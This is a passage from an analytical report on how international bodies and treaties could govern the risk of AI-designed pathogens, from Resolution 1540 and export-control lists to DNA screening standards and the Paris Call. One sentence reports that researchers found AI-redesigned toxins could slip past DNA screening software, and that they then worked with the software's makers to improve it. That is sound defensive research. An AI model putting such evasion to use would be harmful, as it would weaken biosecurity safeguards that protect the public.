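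For diseases still in circulation, WOAH depends on reporting. Its 183 members must notify it within 24 hours when they confirm certain listed diseases or an emerging one. Its definition of an emerging disease includes changes in a known pathogen, so an engineered strain of foot-and-mouth disease would qualify, whoever made it. WOAH also publishes standards on laboratory biosecurity and guidelines on dual-use veterinary research. World Trade Organization rules treat WOAH's standards as the benchmark for trade in animals, so a country that doesn't meet them may lose export markets. This pressure works for disease in livestock, but it doesn't affect a laboratory that exports no animals.

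FAO's main legal instrument against engineered crop diseases is the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty under which countries report and control plant pests. The treaty's definition of "pest" covers any harmful strain of a pathogen, whether natural or engineered. FAO also helps governments investigate animal and crop diseases, and runs the Codex food standards with WHO.

FAO and WOAH have worked with INTERPOL to prepare for attacks on agriculture, mainly through training and exercises. An attacker might find crops and livestock easier targets than people, and the BWC bans weapons against all three. But neither organisation has the authority to investigate a suspected weapons programme or a mandate over AI tools that could help design an animal or plant pathogen. After an attack, their laboratories would probably help identify the organism while other authorities looked for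 the attacker.

The resolution adopting the Pandemic Agreement named FAO, WOAH and the UN Environment Programme as organisations that should help WHO with prevention, but it did not enlarge their powers.

### The biodiversity treaties

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an environmental agreement in force since 2003, is the only treaty written specifically about genetically engineered organisms. It belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on conserving nature and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. The Protocol regulates "living modified organisms", which explicitly include viruses, so it covers an engineered pathogen if the pathogen could harm biodiversity. Governments must also take account of risks to human health.

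The Protocol's main procedure is better suited to regulating seeds than weapons. Before an exporter first ships a modified organism for release into another country's environment, that country's government must receive details, assess the risk and consent. Shipments for use in a sealed laboratory and most medicines for people are exempt from this procedure. A dangerous virus sent from one high-security laboratory to another would therefore usually be exempt, although the Protocol's rules on safe handling would still apply.

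The Protocol comes closest to addressing deliberate misuse in Article 25, which requires parties to prevent and, where appropriate, punish cross-border movements that break their laws implementing it. An affected country may ask the country of origin to remove or destroy the organism at its own expense. This is a sensible remedy for a shipment of illegal maize seed, but it would be nearly useless against a virus already spreading between people. The Protocol also has no inspectors to establish where such a virus came from. A supplementary agreement on liability, in force since 2018, lets countries exempt damage caused by "an act of war or civil unrest" from their national rules.

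The CBD has a broader discussion of synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. In 2022 its members began scanning for new developments, and the expert group they appointed identified the integration of AI and machine learning as a trend that deserved attention. The group was concerned about what organisms designed with AI might do to ecosystems, and whether poorer countries could assess or benefit from them. At their 2024 conference in Cali, governments agreed to prepare a plan to build countries' capacity in synthetic biology. They also welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population.

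In Cali they also set up a fund to which large companies that profit from genetic sequence data should contribute 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. The relevant industries include AI services, so a developer of a biological model might be asked to pay for using this data, though contributions are voluntary in practice. The fund has no mandate to check whether the model is safe.

Conference decisions, including any on synthetic biology from the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, guide governments but don't add treaty obligations. The treaties' influence is also limited because the United States has joined neither and Russia has joined the Convention but not the Protocol. The two countries that hold smallpox are therefore both outside the Protocol, the one agreement on engineered organisms.

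### The United States outside WHO

The United States has now left WHO as well. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and Washington regards it as complete since 22 January 2026, when the required year's notice ended. When the country joined in 1948, Congress had made that notice and the payment of dues conditions for leaving. WHO says the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025.

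WHO keeps the same legal powers, but they now apply to less of the world's biotechnology and AI industry. The United States had already rejected the latest IHR amendments in July 2025. It is less clear whether the earlier version still binds the country, because the IHR have no explicit rule for a member that leaves WHO. In an outbreak, American officials may keep sharing information because it suits them, but other governments would have a weaker basis for demanding it.

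The withdrawal also complicates the pathogen-sharing annex. American companies could still take part, because manufacturers would sign their contracts directly with WHO. But the United States has been negotiating its own health agreements with African governments, and some of these agreements cover access to samples. If American companies can get pathogens through these agreements, they have less reason to promise vaccines to WHO, and the countries that supply the samples lose bargaining power in Geneva.

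WHO's oversight of the smallpox stocks in Atlanta now depends on the goodwill of the United States, which is no longer a member. The World Health Assembly's resolutions never legally bound the United States, which followed them by choice, so its withdrawal did not end a formal duty. But the United States lost its vote on whether the remaining virus should be destroyed, so it has one less reason to keep sending its experiments to WHO for approval.

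## What powers do the Security Council and the Secretary-General hold?

The Security Council can order every UN member state to pass a law, including states that took no part in the decision. It did so for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in 2004 with Resolution 1540. It has debated AI several times since 2023 but has not used this power on it. The Council can also investigate an alleged breach of the BWC, subject to the veto. The Secretary-General has the narrower power to send experts, without a Council vote, to find out whether someone has used a biological weapon.

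### Resolution 1540

In 2003 President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States wanted a resolution making it a crime for private groups to spread weapons of mass destruction. The five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

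The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace and lets the Council impose binding duties and sanctions or authorise force. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing, notes that the resolution does not authorise force, so its effect would depend largely on whether a monitoring committee and supportive governments could get countries to carry it out.

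The main duties are in the first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004).

| Paragraph | What every state must do | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons | A government may not help a terrorist group adapt a biological design tool |
| 2 | Ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transferring or using the weapons, and from assisting or financing such work | The law must cover someone who designs a pathogen for an attack, and that person's accomplices |
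| 3 | Control the weapons and "related materials" through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls | Uncertain, because software and data may not be related materials |

Paragraph 1 of the resolution bans "any form of support", which includes advice. It therefore covers a government that advises a terrorist cell but gives it no material, a case the BWC leaves in doubt. The resolution also binds the few countries that have never joined the BWC.

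A non-state actor is any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so the term includes companies and universities as well as terrorists. Governments must therefore forbid AI developers from helping to make biological weapons. But the Council left the details to national procedures and did not specify whether the ban covers only those who know what their help is for. A country that punishes only those who knowingly help, as the United States does, probably complies.

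### Could a model be a "related material"?

The Council defined "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or national control lists, and that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons.

The first part of this definition fits a biological design tool fairly well, because it mentions design, and export officials already use the word "technology" for technical information as well as machines. The second part is harder to meet, because a model or dataset counts only if it is on a list, and governments wrote most of their lists with microbes, toxins and laboratory equipment in mind.

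A government could add such models to its own list, and would then have to secure them and control their export. However, the Council only encouraged countries to draw up lists, and the text does not make clear whether one country's list creates duties for others. If Britain listed a model and Brazil did not, a Brazilian official could reasonably conclude that Brazil had no duty to control it.

A lawyer might argue that paragraph 3 could cover an AI model that is not on the lists. Its opening words require "effective measures to establish domestic controls" against proliferation, "including" controls over related materials, and "including" suggests that the duty extends beyond those materials. Article IV of the BWC might also cover such a model, but under both provisions each government judges for itself which measures are needed.

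The specific controls in paragraph 3, like national export controls, work poorly for models that people can download. Governments can require a company to protect model weights on its servers, but nobody can account for the copies once the company has published the weights.

### A committee with a long term and few experts

The Council created a committee of all its members to monitor the resolution, at first for two years. It has renewed the committee several times, most recently until 30 November 2032, according to UN Press' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The committee collects reports from governments and matches countries that want help with those that offer it. It has no inspectors and cannot punish a government that does nothing.

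By March 2026, 185 states had sent in a first report on their laws and controls, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Council had originally asked for these reports within six months.

Measures against biological weapons have lagged behind those against nuclear and chemical weapons. A background paper for the 2022 review found that 61 per cent of possible measures were on record worldwide for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons. In *Remarks by Daniel Feakes* (2022), the head of the BWC's support unit drew delegates' attention to the gap. The figures count measures on paper, so a country can do well with laws it never enforces. The previous review, in 2016, had found more legislation overall but a lack of progress in securing chemical and biological materials during production, use, storage and transport,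 according to UN Press' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016), Calling for Framework to Keep Terrorists* (2016).

At the debate on that review, Brian Finlay of the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, said that the committee's nine experts could not keep up with the demands of 193 countries. In March 2026 the committee had only six experts. It also had no chair that month, because Council members were still negotiating over who should lead the Council's committees.

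Some of the difficulty is political. The experts need the committee's approval for their proposals, and one member's objection can block a proposal. The United States wants looser supervision of the experts, while Russia wants strict direction. To win Russia's support for the 2022 renewal, Mexico dropped an annex from the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. American and British diplomats complained afterwards that one member had blocked a stronger text. In August 2025 the 1540 Committee (2025) was still trying to agree on a programme of work for a period ending the following January.

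### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. When one government accuses another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty's last resort is a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia made the only such complaint so far, in 2022.

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence of American-funded military biological programmes there. Its ambassador told the Council that a network of at least 30 laboratories was working on plague, anthrax and other diseases. Ukraine and the United States rejected the allegations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the organisation knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

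Russia then followed the BWC's procedures in order, sending both governments questions in June and calling a formal consultation under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history. Delegates from 89 states parties met in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. The United States said the two accused governments had answered the allegations point by point, while China thought some questions remained open. The meeting ended without consensus.

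On 24 October Russia took its complaint to the Council with a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to report by 30 November. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), some members wanted the text to specify how the commission would work, since it would set a precedent, but Russia did not change the draft.

The Council voted on the draft on 2 November. Russia and China supported it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained. Because the draft received fewer than the nine votes needed to pass, the three votes against it did not count as vetoes.

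UN Press' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) records the abstaining members' reasons. Ireland and Albania saw no credible evidence. Mexico also thought 28 days was too short to set up a commission and get its report. Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also written the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an investigation, and India and Brazil called for negotiations on binding verification.

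The Council was probably right about this complaint, because the evidence was weak. But it had no independent experts to examine the documents, and a well-founded complaint would have gone through the same procedure. If the draft had received nine votes, any of the three Western governments could have vetoed it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Council votes, arguably including those on whether to investigate, but members have mostly ignored this rule for decades. In 2022 the accuser and one of the two accused both voted. A complaint that a state laboratory was using AI to design a weapon would be unlikely to succeed if the laboratory belonged to a permanent member or a close ally of one.

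### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN has another procedure for investigating biological weapons, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, but Russia could not rely on it in this case because it covers only the use of such weapons, and Russia had accused the laboratories of developing them. The General Assembly established the mechanism in 1987 in resolution 42/37 C, and the Security Council reaffirmed it the next year in resolution 620. It is the only international mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

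Any UN member state may report an alleged attack to the Secretary-General. According to PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, the accusing state must have convincing evidence that an attack may have taken place. The Secretary-General then decides whether to investigate, may send a team to the site, and reports the results to all member states. WHO or an AI company could not request an investigation, but either could share its information with a government willing to request one.

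The mechanism grew out of allegations of chemical warfare, including in the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s. UN teams went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013 to investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. The nearest biological case predates the mechanism. In 1981 and 1982 a UN group investigated American allegations that toxins had been used as weapons in Southeast Asia, but reached no firm conclusion.

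Gaining access was the hardest part of the UN investigation in Syria. The Syrian government asked for an investigation in March 2013, but talks over access delayed the team's arrival in Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburbs of Ghouta. The investigators took samples, interviewed survivors and confirmed the use of sarin within four weeks of the attack. Their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. The Secretary-General then called for a study of how to prepare better for the next investigation, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical, Bacteriological (Biological)*.

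The team in Syria could draw on staff from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has permanent inspectors. After a biological attack, the Secretary-General would have to assemble a team from a list of people with other jobs. UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026) counts 649 experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories on this list in July 2026, all nominated by governments. UNODA has run seven basic training courses since 2022, and 16 experts attended the latest, in Johannesburg. If the others were about the same size, roughly one in six of the listed experts has taken the course. South Africa provided staff and facilities for the latest course, and Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom voluntarily helped fund it.

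If someone released a virus designed with AI, a team sent under the Secretary-General's investigation mechanism could collect samples, and laboratories might find signs of engineering in the genome. They would be much less likely to discover which software had proposed the design. The best evidence of that might be chat logs held by a company in another country, which the mechanism gives investigators no power to demand. If the police caught the plotters before a release, the mechanism would not apply, because it covers only alleged use of a weapon.

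It is also legally unclear whether the mechanism covers terrorist attacks, because it deals with possible violations of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and customary international law, which apply mainly to states. The Secretary-General could still reasonably open an investigation, because governments seldom know at first who was behind an attack.

### The Council's debates on AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. At that meeting, Secretary-General Guterres expressed alarm about AI's interaction with biotechnology and several other fields, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a system that can help biologists might also help someone build a biological weapon. The Council returned to AI in December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026.

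At the 2025 debate, many speakers called for formal controls on military AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the main American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A day earlier, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

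Biological weapons came up more directly on 23 September 2026, when France convened a meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*, 2026). He also proposed systems that would let governments evaluate the most advanced models and verify their capabilities (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

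The proposed ban would add little by itself, because the BWC and Resolution 1540 already prohibit biological weapons regardless of how they are made. A new agreement would matter more if it specified what governments must do about AI models, so the proposal on evaluation and verification is more important than the ban.

The government statements quoted in press reports discussed AI in general, not the ban. France called for common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with any international dialogue based on consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

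Public reports show no binding decision from any of these meetings. Members can find it hard to agree even on non-binding language about technology. Earlier that September, they were due to adopt a statement on terrorism. Such a statement creates no legal duties, but all fifteen members must agree to it. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) described the talks as reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology.

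Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that may threaten international peace, without waiting for a member to raise it. Secretaries-General have seldom invoked the article formally, and the Council doesn't have to act on what they raise.

### Could the Council legislate again?

Supporters of a new resolution can point to Resolution 1540, which took seven months to negotiate, according to SIPRI, whereas diplomats spent more than six years on a verification protocol for the BWC without reaching agreement. A resolution would also bind all UN members at once, without ratification by their parliaments.

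The Council could require governments to make developers test their most capable models for biological risk, protect the weights of dangerous ones and report suspected weapons work to the authorities. It could also add software and genetic data to the definition of "related materials" in its 2004 resolution. The Council allowed for such measures in that resolution, saying that it might "take further decisions which may be required".

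Any permanent member could veto such a resolution. The United States wrote the first draft of Resolution 1540 but now opposes international control of AI, and its companies build many of the leading models. However, its objection is to central control, and Resolution 1540 involves very little, since governments write their own laws and a committee reads their reports. This approach comes close to the national controls that Russia said in September it wanted. An American administration that hopes to enforce the BWC could support a resolution limited to biological weapons without accepting a world regulator for AI. None of the five permanent members is known to have proposed such a resolution.

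The Security Council might find it harder to secure legitimacy for binding rules on AI than it did for Resolution 1540 in 2004. At an open meeting that April, most delegations accepted the resolution's aim, but most also had reservations about fifteen states making general law for all the others. With AI, the permanent members would be writing rules for an industry that two of them, the United States and China, dominate, and any of the five could veto measures against itself. Developing countries could fairly suspect that the rules would limit their access to biological models while changing little for those who already have them. The Council could ease some of these concerns by drafting in public, promising technical help and setting an expiry date, but wide consultation would reduce the speed that makes the Council attractive.

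Experience with Resolution 1540 also suggests that compliance would be slow. Eighteen years after its adoption, countries had only half of the possible biological measures on record. In 2016 New Zealand's foreign minister complained that Tuvalu and Nauru faced the same administrative burdens as France and the United Kingdom, often over requirements with little relevance to them. That problem would be worse for rules on advanced AI, because most countries have no leading developer to regulate. A technical threshold for dangerous models could also become obsolete before many parliaments acted on it.

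A universal duty would make more sense for laboratories and companies that synthesise DNA, because they operate in far more countries and someone who wants to avoid the rules can go to the least regulated one. If the Council legislates, it would probably achieve more by requiring controls on who can obtain synthetic DNA than by trying to define a dangerous AI model.

The committee could take a smaller step at its next review, due by December 2027. Members could ask governments whether their laws cover biological models and genetic data. They could also add advice on both to their voluntary guide to export controls (UNODA, 2026), though any committee member could block the advice and governments could ignore it.

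## What do international bodies outside the United Nations cover?

Governments that want to move faster than the UN can form small groups with partners they choose. These groups agree on which biological equipment needs an export licence, pay for security at foreign laboratories and test AI models. Engineers and private foundations write rules for laboratories and companies that sell DNA. Very little of this is binding, and several of the countries whose cooperation matters most have stayed out or were never invited.

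| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU | No, but members put its lists into national law |
| Global Partnership | About 30 countries, led by the G7 | No |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards bodies from some 170 countries | No, unless a law or contract requires a standard |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | A private foundation with no member states | No |
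| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Yes |
| OECD AI principles | 38 members and some other governments | No |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | No |
| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies by 10 November 2026 | No |

### The Australia Group's lists

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly from imported materials. Its members agree on lists of pathogens, equipment and software, and each government requires licences to export them and decides its own licence applications. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes the group as informal but its lists as de facto international standards. Resolution 1540 requires export controls and the BWC's members have called for them, but neither the resolution nor the treaty lists the goods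 to control. The Australia Group provides such lists, which many non-members also use.

The Australia Group can change its lists quickly. In May 2021 members decided to add software for machines that make and assemble DNA, and they later adopted the change by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The United States published a matching rule that October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). The group probably moves faster than the BWC because its members, which don't include China, Russia or Iran, mostly want the same thing. The voting rule doesn't explain the difference, since one objection can block a decision in the BWC too.

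The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers automated machines that produce continuous strands of DNA or RNA more than 500 letters long. It also covers software that is designed for those machines and can turn digital sequence data into working genetic elements. A company needs a licence to export such a machine with its software. A biological design tool that proposes a genome but doesn't run a synthesiser probably isn't covered, because members control software only where the list specifically mentions it.

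Members also control "technology" directly associated with a listed pathogen, including data sent electronically, and the group's examples of technical data include "models". A lawyer might argue that this covers privately held model weights trained to redesign a listed virus. However, the drafters almost certainly meant engineering models, and they exempted basic research and anything in the public domain. If the argument succeeded, a developer might need a licence to send a tool to one foreign laboratory but would not need one to post the same tool online for everyone.

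The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names viruses one by one. The group also controls modified organisms that carry certain genes from listed agents, but the list might not cover a newly invented virus that is unlike any of them. As a fallback, many governments have a "catch-all" rule that lets officials stop an unlisted export if they have reason to think it is meant for a weapon.

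The group's lists may have some legal force beyond its membership. Resolution 1540 requires every state to control the items covered by certain arrangements. If the group counts as one of them, even a country that had no say in the 2021 decision arguably has to control synthesiser software. Such a country could reply that the Security Council never named the group.

Members of the Australia Group discussed AI at their June 2026 meeting in Paris and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). The statement does not announce a control on biological AI models. It also reports that Albania and Montenegro formally pledged in 2025 to follow the group's rules without joining. They were the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015, which is slow growth for a group that wants its lists to be universal.

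Brockmann also notes renewed criticism of the Australia Group. Governments that object to export restrictions can raise their complaint in the BWC, where they can cite Article X and withhold consensus. So although the group's members can update its list in a few months, the list can contribute to a dispute that delays the BWC for years.

### Money for other countries' laboratories

In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that became the G7 after suspending Russia in 2014, set up the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The partnership at first worked mainly to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union. Its members now also pay for laboratory security, training and disease surveillance in other parts of the world. The Australia Group credits it with coordinating responses to biological threats and countering disinformation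 about them.

The Global Partnership complements the UN's work fairly well. The 1540 committee has no large fund of its own for governments that ask for help, whereas the Partnership brings donors together. But the donors choose the projects, so a country on bad terms with the G7 is unlikely to get much help, even if its laboratories are poorly guarded. Russia, once the main recipient, no longer takes part.

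### Standards for laboratories and synthetic DNA

ISO has a much broader membership than the export control groups, including national standards bodies from China, Russia, Iran and the United States. Its 2019 laboratory standard, ISO 35001, requires organisations to identify their biological hazards, make named people responsible for them, train staff, record incidents and correct what went wrong. Outside auditors can check compliance. WHO offers similar advice but has no comparable system of audits for ordinary laboratories.

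A 2024 standard, ISO 20688-2, covers the production of synthetic genes, including the screening of orders. To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Patrick and Barton list stronger laboratory standards and DNA screening among their immediate priorities. Both ISO standards are voluntary, and a supplier that skips screening can save money. The standards would have more effect if governments and research funders refused to buy from suppliers that don't comply.

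IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva that grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, tries to make compliance cheaper. Since 2024 it has offered free screening software, so that small suppliers do not have to build their own. AI makes screening harder, because a design tool can propose a sequence that keeps a dangerous function but that the software does not recognize. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that some redesigned toxins could get through, and worked with the makers of screening software to improve it. The team then asked IBBIS to decide who may see the sensitive details. This is an unusual responsibility for a private foundation, and it depends entirely on researchers choosing to hand over their data.

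### A binding treaty without defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. States outside Europe helped negotiate it and may join. Parties must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. No UN treaty places such duties on governments specifically for AI.

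The convention does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

A government could reasonably decide that the convention covers a public chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, because the chatbot threatens the right to life. The convention would not cover a design tool in an army's laboratory, and it might not cover a company's unreleased model. Each government may also choose whether to apply the convention directly to private companies or to take other measures. Because of these limits, the convention adds less to the BWC on biological weapons than its binding status suggests.

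### Who tests the models

The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rely on disclosure. The G7's 2023 code of conduct asks developers to examine whether their models lower the barriers to biological weapons. The OECD collects and publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code, which makes practices easier to compare, but it does not audit the answers.

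In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded a network of government AI institutes, which is now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes' staff test AI models themselves, whereas the UN's AI Panel can only summarise research. The institutes usually need the developer's agreement to test a model before its release.

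The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, including on biology. Up to mid-2025, the network's own early exercises covered less sensitive subjects, such as performance in different languages, fraud and cybersecurity, but not biological weapons. One likely reason is that a realistic biological test can itself reveal useful information. Two close allies with arrangements for handling secrets can share such a test more easily than ten governments can, and sharing it among all the UN's 193 member states would be harder still.

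### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies signed it alongside governments, which they cannot do with a treaty like the BWC. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its list of companies no longer included Japan's Sakana AI.

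*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Without Google and Meta, two large developers, any common approach to testing is weaker. The signatories recognised the danger of people removing the safeguards from open models, but Meta and the Chinese companies that have released many such models made no promise about it.

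The first of the three main commitments includes biology. Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to misuse in the "cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They will publish their "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format and set up a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. The exception for sensitive findings is sensible, but it will probably keep much of what matters about biology from being published.

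The commitment on warnings fits biological risk less well. The signatories want to share timely information on "cyber and AI control incidents" and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Only the second phrase could cover a company's warning that it had caught a customer designing a pathogen. The signatories also agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so the company would have no agreed place to send its warning.

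Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Even so, it gives outsiders something specific to ask for, and they can cite the promise if OpenAI or Anthropic has published no comparable findings in a year's time.

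### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Officials from the United States and China, the two most important absentees, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, alongside trade consultations that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described as candid and constructive. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

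After a summit in Washington later that week, China and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention biology or define an incident. The announcements also did not include the ban on using AI to make biological weapons that Anthropic's chief executive had proposed to the Security Council a few days earlier.

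The channel could still be useful in a biological emergency. If American police found that a group had used a Chinese open model to plan an attack, they would want the developer's help in understanding what the model could do. A direct line between the two governments might get that help within hours. But either government might prefer to keep such evidence secret, and the published statements do not oblige either one to share it.

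Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said their leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle is more relevant to missiles than to biological weapons, because scientists in a secret weapons laboratory could follow it by making every decision themselves and using AI only for advice.

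### The countries left out

In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body counted the countries that took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including OECD, G20 and G7 texts and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 68 had joined at least one, and 118 had joined none.

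| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The 2024 count is now historical. It left out regional initiatives and the UN's own work, and it treated signing a short statement as equal to helping draft a treaty. Since then, the UN's Global Dialogue has given almost every government a place to speak. Leaders from more than twenty countries called in September 2026 for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which belong to the two regional groups with the most countries left out in 2024, joined the Paris Call. Only four of the seven countries that had joined every initiative in the count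 did so.

In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg reports. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries have made much the same complaint about biological export controls for decades.

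More countries can take part in discussions than in 2024, but access to the technical work has widened much less. Limiting some of that work to a small group is defensible, because publishing every biological test would help attackers, and a control list written with governments suspected of running weapons programmes might protect their suppliers. Excluding a country is harder to justify when it has no such programme and only lacks experts or money.

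Such a country can copy the Australia Group's public lists for free, but it does not see the confidential exchanges behind them. It will be able to read the ordinary test results that the Paris signatories publish, but probably not the sensitive biology results, which it would need to judge whether a model on sale to its citizens is dangerous.

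## Who would act if an outbreak were traced to a pathogen designed with AI?

The government of the country where people fell ill would lead the response, with help from WHO. Finding out who made the pathogen would be harder. The Secretary-General could send experts if a government alleged an attack, and the Security Council could order a wider inquiry if no permanent member vetoed it. Neither WHO nor the Secretary-General could make an AI company hand over its records.

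Suppose a small group uses a commercial AI model hosted in one country to plan an attack. The group orders genetic material from a company in a second country and releases a virus in a third. At first, doctors there know only that people in two distant cities have the same unusual illness. Two weeks later a laboratory finds signs that the virus was engineered, and after two months the police seize a laptop with a chatbot account on it.

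| Stage | Who may act | Who must ask | What can pass to others | Where authority stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and verification | Affected government and WHO | Nobody, because reporting is a duty | Case numbers and laboratory results, mostly in confidence | WHO cannot enter without consent |
| Emergency declaration | WHO's Director-General | Nobody, though the affected government has a say | Advice to all governments | Nobody can enforce the advice |
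| First suspicion of an attack | The affected country's police and health officials | The affected government, if it wants foreign help | Whatever that government chooses to share | WHO cannot investigate a possible attack |
| UN investigation | Secretary-General | Any UN member state | A report to all member states | The team cannot compel witnesses or companies |
| Appeals under the BWC | States parties | A state party | Answers that governments volunteer | Nobody rules on who is right |
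| Security Council action | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | Any UN member may raise the matter | Findings of any inquiry the Council orders | Nobody can override a veto |
| Criminal inquiry | Police and courts in each country | Police in one country must ask those in another | Whatever treaties and national laws allow | No international police force can make arrests |
| Questions to the developer | Authorities in the developer's country | Foreign police, through those authorities | Chat logs and account details | No UN official can demand them |

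### The health response

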